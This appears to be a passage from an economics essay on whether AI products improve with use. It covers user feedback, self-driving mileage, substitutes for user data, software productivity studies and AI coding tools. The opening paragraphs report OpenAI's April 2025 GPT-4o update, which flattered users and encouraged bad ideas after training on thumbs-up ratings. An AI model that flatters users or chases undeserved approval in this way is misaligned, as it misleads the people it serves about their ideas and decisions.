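In April 2025, OpenAI's use of feedback from users contributed to a worse product. On April 25 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI said in early May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened an existing reward that had kept flattery in check.

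This problem is the bias term, B, in the formula for statistical error. More ratings reduce σ²/n, so the developer can measure more precisely what makes people press the thumbs-up button, but they don't reduce B, the gap between pleasing someone at that moment and helping them. A model trained heavily on a biased signal can even get worse as data accumulate, because it gets better at finding answers that earn undeserved approval. An experience curve can't represent this decline, because it assumes that experience can only help.

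OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent the mistake. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the A/B tests with users looked favorable, and the company went ahead. An A/B test can show that training on user data changed how users react, but whether the product became better depends on which reaction is measured. Cursor's measure, whether code is still in place later, is probably a safer guide than an immediate rating, because the programmer has had time to find mistakes.

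### Miles driven and miles that teach

Driverless cars were an early test of the idea that the company with the most data would win. Oxera's *Is knowledge power* (2021) lists them among the products that become more accurate with use. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that regulators worldwide would probably require about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved self-driving cars, and that Tesla's cars were collecting data from just over 3 million miles a day.

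By early 2025, Tesla's customers had driven about 3 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software, always with a person responsible for the car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven about 57 million miles with nobody at the wheel, roughly one fiftieth as many. Yet Waymo already sold rides without a driver in several cities, while Tesla put an employee in each car when it opened its ride service in Austin that June.

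Waymo also had better evidence of safety. In 2025 Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared those 57 million miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Tesla's figures for supervised driving don't measure how safely the software drives on its own, because the person in the driver's seat prevents some of the crashes it would have caused.

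The comparison does not isolate the effect of data, because Waymo's cars carry laser sensors and radar and rely on detailed maps of a limited area, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras and customers can use them almost anywhere. Even with fifty times as many miles, Tesla did not make up for these differences. Most miles are also uneventful. The millionth hour on a clear highway adds little, as does another search for a popular query. The valuable data come from rare events, such as a child running out from behind a truck. Supervised cars can record such events too, but a company has to find them among billions of ordinary miles and work out what the car should have done.

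Waymo's self-driving cars seem to have improved with experience, but not at a stable rate. Companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver in California report every disengagement, which is when the driver has to take over or the software hands back control. Waymo drove about 1,200 miles per disengagement in its report for 2015 and about 30,000 in 2020. Over the same period, its cumulative test mileage in the state rose from 0.4 million to 4.8 million, so disengagements per mile fell by about 60% with each doubling of mileage. In 2021, however, the distance between disengagements dropped to about 8,000 miles, and including that year lowers this learning rate to about 37%.

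A likely reason is that Waymo was testing much more in the dense traffic of San Francisco, so a mile in 2021 was harder than a mile in 2020. The unit had changed, as it did when Lockheed introduced a new version of the TriStar. The reports also leave out Waymo's earlier driving and its miles in other states, which affects the number of doublings. Companies also have some discretion over what counts as a disengagement. The reports don't cover driving by Tesla's customers, because California treats their software as driver assistance.

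### Substitutes for user data

Even when user data improve a product, a company may be able to get the same improvement without them. According to Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021), better AI and public datasets have removed most of the value that speech recognition companies got from learning from their own customers. A new company can therefore start with accurate software before it has any customers. Several substitutes for user data have had a similar effect on language models.

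Developers can also pay people for training data. Most of the requests used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, came from the company's customers, but about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of them and ranked the model's attempts at others. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The customers' requests showed what people wanted to ask, while the judgments about good answers came from contractors whom any competitor could have hired. Developers now hire specialists to do the same work on harder subjects.

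When a computer can check the answers to a task, a developer can train a model on it without customers or contractors judging each answer. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model by reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, rewarding it mainly for getting them right. The model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. A developer can get more of this practice by buying more computing power. Jackson and colleagues write that simulated coding tasks are still the main way to train models like Cursor's Composer, and that live feedback supplements them.

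Their reason for adding live feedback suggests that user data are hardest to replace when developers would otherwise have to simulate the user. It is much easier to simulate the computer on which an agent works than the person who gives the agent vague instructions and changes their mind. Testing that a program runs doesn't show whether it is what the customer had in mind.

Synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model, are a cheaper substitute for human-written answers, and they can come from a competitor's product. In 2023 a group at Stanford had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples for less than $500 and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that behaved much like OpenAI's in early tests. If OpenAI had improved its model's answers using what it learned from customers, some of that knowledge passed to Alpaca.

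This kind of copying weakens the fourth link in the flywheel. The leader keeps its records private, but every answer it gives reveals what it learned. OpenAI forbids customers to use its answers to build competing models, and a company can limit suspicious accounts, but it still has to show customers the answers. A copier stays behind because it has to wait for the leader's release. It also cannot copy what the leader knows about individual users, so that knowledge should be harder to copy than what the leader learns across users.

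A company that can buy expert answers, generate examples and run automatic checks will improve its models as it spends more, even if it has few customers. Beyond what this spending achieves, user feedback probably helps most in fitting a model to people's habits and wishes, and less in solving hard problems.

### Permission to learn

A company can learn only from the data it is allowed to use, and the amount has been changing. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on conversations from free and individual paid accounts unless users declined, which it had not previously done by default. For users who allow training, it extended how long it keeps their data from 30 days to five years. The changes did not apply to customers who use Claude under commercial terms. In May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it, Meta had begun training on public posts by adults in the European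 Union and on their questions to its AI.

Such exemptions mean that more use doesn't always bring more experience. If businesses account for most of a company's tokens and the company may not train on their work, total use can grow quickly while the usable data grow slowly. A new policy can also add a large amount of data overnight without any change in use. Anyone who fits a curve through such a change would mistake a legal decision for faster or slower learning.

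AI companies especially want business data because it shows skilled people at work. In the weeks before August 2026, when SpaceX was still buying Cursor, Cursor's engineers found a potential problem while developing Grok Bot, a personal agent for SpaceX. Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. SpaceX has also discussed buying customer records from failed startups to train Grok. Constantin (2026) points out in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell records it never had the right to sell. If such purchases became common, one company could buy experience supplied by another company's customers.

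Copyright law affects how easily developers can do without user data, because it changes the cost of substitutes such as books. In June 2025, a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies.

Governments have also begun to make leading companies share data from their users. The European Union's Digital Markets Act gives rival search engines the right to ask for Google's data on queries and clicks. In September 2025, a US judge ordered Google to provide some of its search index and user data to qualified competitors. Google keeps its own copy of the data, so sharing need not make its results worse.

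Klein and colleagues support the European rule because their experiment suggests that a small search engine would use the data to improve its results for rare queries. They cite a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which a dominant firm's data let it imitate any innovation cheaply. Investors foresee this and refuse to fund challengers, so the dominant firm has little reason to innovate. Sharing the data would encourage both the dominant firm and its challengers to put more effort into innovation.

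Hagiu and Wright are more cautious. In their model, a firm sells below cost early on because it expects the data from those customers to give it an advantage later. If it knows it will have to share the data, early customers are worth less to it, so it may offer them a smaller discount. Sharing would improve the losing firm's product, but customers could pay more while both firms are still learning.

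## Software engineering: a trade with little visible learning at industry level

An AI company also gains experience through its own engineers, much of whose work is ordinary programming. If practice steadily made programming cheaper, the industry's records should show it. Software has a reputation as an exception to the experience curve, an industry that produces more every year without getting much better at it. The records do not settle whether software deserves this reputation, because they conflict on whether productivity has risen at all.

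### Three databases, three trends

Software productivity is a project's output divided by the effort spent on it. *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* gives lines of code and function points as the most common measures of output. Function points are an attempt to measure what a program does for its users. Someone lists the data users can enter, the reports they can get and the files the program keeps, then gives each item points, with more for complicated ones.

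*An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* (Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues) covers 602 projects by Finnish companies between 1978 and 2003. Projects before 1995 delivered an average of 0.177 function points per hour of work, and those from 1997 onwards 0.233, a gain of about a third. Most of the improvement came before the early 1990s. Productivity then fell until about 1997 and recovered slowly.

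If the typical projects in the two groups were about ten years apart, productivity grew by roughly 3% a year. The Finnish figures are still compatible with a fairly ordinary experience curve, which measures improvement per doubling of cumulative output rather than per year. If the total amount of software ever written grew by 15% a year, it doubled twice in those ten years, while the hours per function point fell by about a quarter. That is a learning rate of 13% per doubling. Nobody has counted all the software ever written, so the true rate could be quite different.

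Other databases give less encouraging results. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* covers more than 10,000 business systems completed since 1980. QSM, which helps clients estimate software project costs, uses a productivity index that combines the amount of code with the time and effort spent on it. The index peaked in the 1990s and has been flat since 2000. ISBSG's *Global IT Industry Productivity Is Worse Now Than It Was 20 Years* (2011) reports that productivity fell 66% between 1989 and 2009, based on a collection of nearly 6,000 projects that organizations around the world submitted.

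Changes in the projects themselves may explain much of this disagreement. In QSM's data, large projects score better than small ones on every measure of productivity, and the average project now delivers about 67% less new code than in the early 1980s. Average productivity could therefore fall even if every team was as good as before, and QSM has suggested that this explains an apparent decline. Premraj and colleagues found that larger projects were more productive only in maintenance work, where a project twice as large took about 17% less effort per function point. For new systems, effort rose almost exactly in line with size.

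Quality changed too. ISBSG reports that almost no projects had formal quality assurance at the start of the 1990s, while close to 80% did by 2008. Checking takes time, so a function point in 2008 probably cost more partly because it was more reliable. The reverse happened with the Liberty ships, whose falling labor hours hid a decline in quality.

Averages for a whole country or industry also hide large differences between companies. In the Finnish data, differences between companies accounted for 26% of the variation in productivity, and the year accounted for only 8%. Banks roughly doubled their productivity between the two periods, while manufacturers hardly improved. The organization that runs the database suggested that the banks were benefiting from heavy investment in new system designs during the 1990s. If so, their gains came from investment rather than practice.

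### What the counts leave out

The biggest problem with measuring productivity in lines of code is that good programmers avoid writing them. Suppose an online shop needs a login system, a payment system and a catalogue, and each takes 100 hours and 1,000 lines. The shop takes 300 hours to build, at 10 lines an hour. Some years later, free libraries (collections of ready-made code) handle logins and payments, and connecting each one takes 5 hours. The next shop takes 110 hours, 63% less than the first, but its programmers write only about 1,000 lines, or 9 an hour, so their measured productivity has fallen.

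This is close to how QSM measures output, since it counts only new and modified code. Its typical project in the 1980s delivered more than 2.5 times as much new code as today's, with less than twice the effort. New code per hour has therefore fallen by at least a fifth, but finished systems now also include reused code, which QSM doesn't count.

Cost per function point would show that an online shop had become cheaper to build if the count included what the libraries do. But function points don't measure whether the shop is fast, secure or easy to use, and programmers spend much of their time on those qualities.

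A price index could in principle avoid these problems by following the cost of the same product over time, but for most software no product stays the same. When the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to treat software as investment in 1999, it priced packaged, custom and in-house programs separately. *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (Parker and Grimm, 2000) describes the method. For in-house programs, the Bureau used an index of programmers' pay and other input costs, which amounts to assuming that programmers' productivity never changes. For custom programs, it gave that index a weight of three quarters and the packaged index a weight of one quarter. If the in-house and custom indexes show little learning, that is mostly because of the Bureau's assumption.

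Packaged programs are easier to price, and they did get cheaper. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, estimated how much buyers paid for each feature of a spreadsheet program. Adjusted for features, prices fell by 16% a year between 1987 and 1992, although unadjusted prices rose slightly. Abel, Berndt and White (2003), in *Price Indexes for Microsoft's Personal Computer Software Products*, found a fall of about 4% a year between 1993 and 2001. They compared each product's price only with its own earlier price, which leaves out most of the improvement in new versions.

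Even a good price index for packaged software would not measure what programmers learned, because economies of scale also lower the cost per copy. If a program costs F to write and N people buy it, each copy has to recover F/N. Doubling the number of buyers halves that amount, so a curve of cost against copies sold has a learning rate of 50% even if nobody works on the program again.

### Brooks and the limits of better tools

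Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single advance in technology or management would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. The essential ones lie in deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. The accidental ones come from the tools, such as a clumsy programming language or a slow computer. If accidental difficulties take up a share a of the work, removing all of them multiplies productivity by

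1/(1 − a)

If half of programming effort is accidental, meaning it comes from the tools rather than the problem itself, removing all of it doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires the accidental share to be at least 90%. Brooks thought earlier inventions had already removed much of the accidental work. He credited high-level languages, which are closer to mathematics or English than to machine instructions, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

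Brooks's prediction leaves room for a lot of learning, though it is often quoted as if it denied that programmers learn. An improvement of 20% a year compounds to about sixfold in ten years, and several techniques together could bring more than tenfold. Brooks also thought it was unfair to compare software with hardware, because no other technology had improved as fast as computer hardware. He recommended buying existing programs instead of writing new ones, which can save a company almost the entire cost of a program but does not raise its programmers' output per hour.

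### Learning in people and teams

Studies inside companies have found that programmers do learn from experience. *Learning from Experience in Software Development* (Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa, 2007) analyzed more than 14 years of work on one telecommunications product, from the start of its development. The work consisted largely of requests to modify the system. No two requests were identical, but they were probably as close to a repeated unit as programming offers.

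Productivity rose with experience. Experience with the same system helped most when one developer completed a request alone, but experience with a variety of related systems was more important for groups and larger units. Experience with unrelated systems helped least in every case, so the total amount of code a programmer has written would be a poor measure of experience. Experience also carried over only partly at Lockheed, from one version of the TriStar to the next.

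In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) used personnel records from an Indian software company to measure how often the members of each team had worked together before. Teams with more shared experience performed better, and so did teams whose members had spent longer in their current roles. The number of years people had been at the company had no consistent effect.

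*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) reports the size of the benefit across 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees at Wipro. Familiarity was the number of times team members had worked together in the previous three years, adjusted for team size. When familiarity rose by 50%, defects fell by 19% and deviations from the budget by 30%. If defects followed a power law in familiarity, doubling familiarity would cut them by about 30%, more than the 20% reduction typical of manufacturing costs.

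The comparison is loose, because fewer defects and better budgeting are not the same as fewer hours per program. Managers may also keep successful teams together, so good performance could cause familiarity as well as result from it. Still, Huckman and Staats give a plausible reason why familiarity would help. Members of a new team do not know who knows what, but once they find out, they can use that knowledge again on the next project.

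### How teams can learn while the industry stands still

Shared experience of this kind disappears when a team breaks up. The members keep their own skills but have to learn to work with new colleagues. If companies form and dissolve teams at a steady rate, the average time that teammates have worked together stays the same from year to year. Established teams can then outperform new ones every year without the industry's overall performance improving.

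Growth in the workforce has a similar effect. If the number of programmers doubles every five years and nobody leaves, half of all programmers will always have less than five years' experience. Each may improve quickly, but average experience does not rise. New tools also make old experience less valuable. In QSM's sample, the most common language changed from COBOL in the 1980s and 1990s to Java after 2000, and a programmer with twenty years of COBOL had to relearn a lot.

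Another reason is that programmers get little of the repetition that gave Wright's workers their practice. Lockheed had to build each TriStar, but anyone can copy a program for almost nothing, so programmers are paid mainly to write new ones. Brooks noticed that repetition is also rare within a program, because programmers combine similar parts into one shared piece of code.

When programmers learn how to solve a common problem, they often put the solution into a library. Other people can then use it without learning how to solve the problem themselves, and the problem is no longer part of the work that the industry's statistics measure. The remaining work has no library yet and is usually harder. This kind of learning can be very valuable and still leave output per hour unchanged.

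Customers also ask for more as software gets cheaper. QSM notes that business systems still do much the same jobs, such as payroll and order entry, but have moved from single mainframes to networks of connected services, which are harder to design. AI developers have similarly used cheaper computation to train larger models.

The studies indicate that programmers do learn. It seems that much of what they learn applies only to particular systems and teams, and that industry statistics mostly do not capture the knowledge that spreads more widely.

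### Faster programs, not faster programmers

A program can become far faster after it is written, even if programming gets no cheaper. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US president, gives an example from linear programming. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000, roughly a doubling every year.

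Broader tests have found slower progress. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers on many problems in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. Over the two decades, better algorithms made linear programming about 9 times as fast, and a harder version, in which some answers must be whole numbers, about 50 times as fast. A ninefold gain in twenty years is a doubling about every six years, which is far slower than in the production-planning example but much faster than the Finnish programmers' 3% a year.

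Function points would not measure these gains. A solver that takes one minute accepts the same inputs and gives the same answers as one that takes 82 years, so both have the same function point count. If developers spent ten years making the solver faster, their measured productivity for that period would be close to zero.

Algorithms have improved unevenly. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known ways to solve one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. Better algorithms helped more on larger problems. At a problem size of one thousand, 18% of families had improved faster than hardware, compared with 30% at one million and 43% at one billion.

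Problem size matters because the number of steps can grow more slowly with a new algorithm than with an old one. Suppose an old method needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs n × log₂(n). The new method takes about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Users therefore gain more from an old discovery as they move to larger problems. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with the Transformer.

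Progress can also end completely. Sorting a list of n items by comparing two at a time takes at least about n × log₂(n) comparisons, and John von Neumann's merge sort of 1945 already came close to that minimum. Researchers do not know the minimum computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance, so they cannot tell how much room for improvement is left.

### Which of the two AI resembles

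Reaching a fixed AI result with less computation is the same kind of progress as making a solver faster. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study and the NanoGPT speedrun both measure how efficiently a program runs, not how many hours people spend writing it. The slow productivity growth recorded in databases of business software is therefore a poor reason to expect slow gains in algorithmic efficiency.

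AI research also resembles solver development because it usually has a clear target. A researcher who changes a training method can run it and see whether the loss falls, whereas an engineer who redesigns a payroll system gets no comparable score and may wait months to find out whether customers like it. Quick, reliable feedback suits the trial and error that Muth's search theory describes. But AI may look typical of fast-improving algorithms partly because people chose to study it after it had improved. About half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's study would have given a very different impression.

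Building each new leading model is more like ordinary programming than manufacturing. Engineers rarely build the same model twice, they share solutions through libraries such as PyTorch, and each new model is usually more ambitious than the last. A developer could therefore need more people for every new model even as last year's results become cheap to reproduce.

### AI coding tools: practice or better equipment?

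AI tools may now be lowering the cost of writing software, although METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that they slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

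METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and this time AI reduced their working time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the developers new to the study, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The trial also cannot show why the returning developers improved, because by then they had both more practice with AI and better tools.

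In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (recorded changes to the code) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

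The gains shrank at each step between writing code and releasing a product:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before adoption = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposed sets of changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Counting lines of code would suggest that programmers had become 17 times as productive. Under Brooks's formula, removing 23% of the work would produce a 1.3-fold gain in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps had not.

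They explain the pattern by the human work that still has to follow the coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. With this elasticity, output is

(0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

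Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The limit rises if AI also takes over the later stages. An agent that can design, review and test a program may reduce even the essential work, which Brooks assumed people would still have to do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The typical pull request had also grown, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an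 automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, though quality could have fallen in ways this measure misses.

Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a developer's pay and benefits came to $10,000 a month, the labor cost per pull request would have fallen from about $472 to $226. The tool would have added about $19 to the later figure, and the total saving would still be 48%.

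He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of getting the tool from the effect of practice with it. They compared changes in each developer's output with changes in coworkers' output in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started to use AI, and was higher among developers who had accumulated more AI-written code. Together, the two effects had multiplied output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the company's doubling in output occurred across all developers at about the same time, and AI could have caused all, some or none of it.

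The estimate for accumulated use can be read as an experience curve. Its exponent is 0.025, so each doubling of a developer's AI-written code was associated with a fall of about 1.7% in the time per pull request, compared with 20% for Wright's airframes. The effect adds up to about 30% only because developers had accumulated tens of thousands of lines, roughly 16 doublings from the first line. On such a curve, half of the logarithmic gain comes from the first few hundred lines, which an AI tool can write in an afternoon. Much of the apparent benefit of practice may therefore come from having the tool at all. Developers who were getting more done for other reasons would also have accumulated more AI-written code.

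The evidence on new models seems to conflict. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users, compared with other developers, after any of three major model releases. Demirer and colleagues found that gains followed the timing of major launches and grew with each new generation of tools. The results may differ because the studies used different comparisons. He and colleagues removed any effect shared by all developers in the same month, which could include much of the benefit of a new model. After the last release, they also had only 36 developers still working without AI. Demirer and colleagues compared AI users with developers from a year earlier, so their estimate included the benefit of better models.

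Epoch AI studied 7,524 sets of changes made to the public code of OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each set without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. The estimates may be too high, but if they are right, practice alone could not have let a programmer do that much in a day without AI.

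Most of the gain from AI coding tools therefore seems to come from better equipment, and less of it from learning to use that equipment. For a software company, a new coding model is like the cranes that Liberty shipyards installed during World War II. The tool's maker may have learned from its users, as Cursor did with Composer, but that experience belongs to the maker rather than the software company.

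If He and colleagues' curve holds, a developer who has accumulated 50,000 lines of AI-written code will gain less than 2% from the next 50,000. Larger gains would have to come from better models or from changes in how companies review and release AI-written code.
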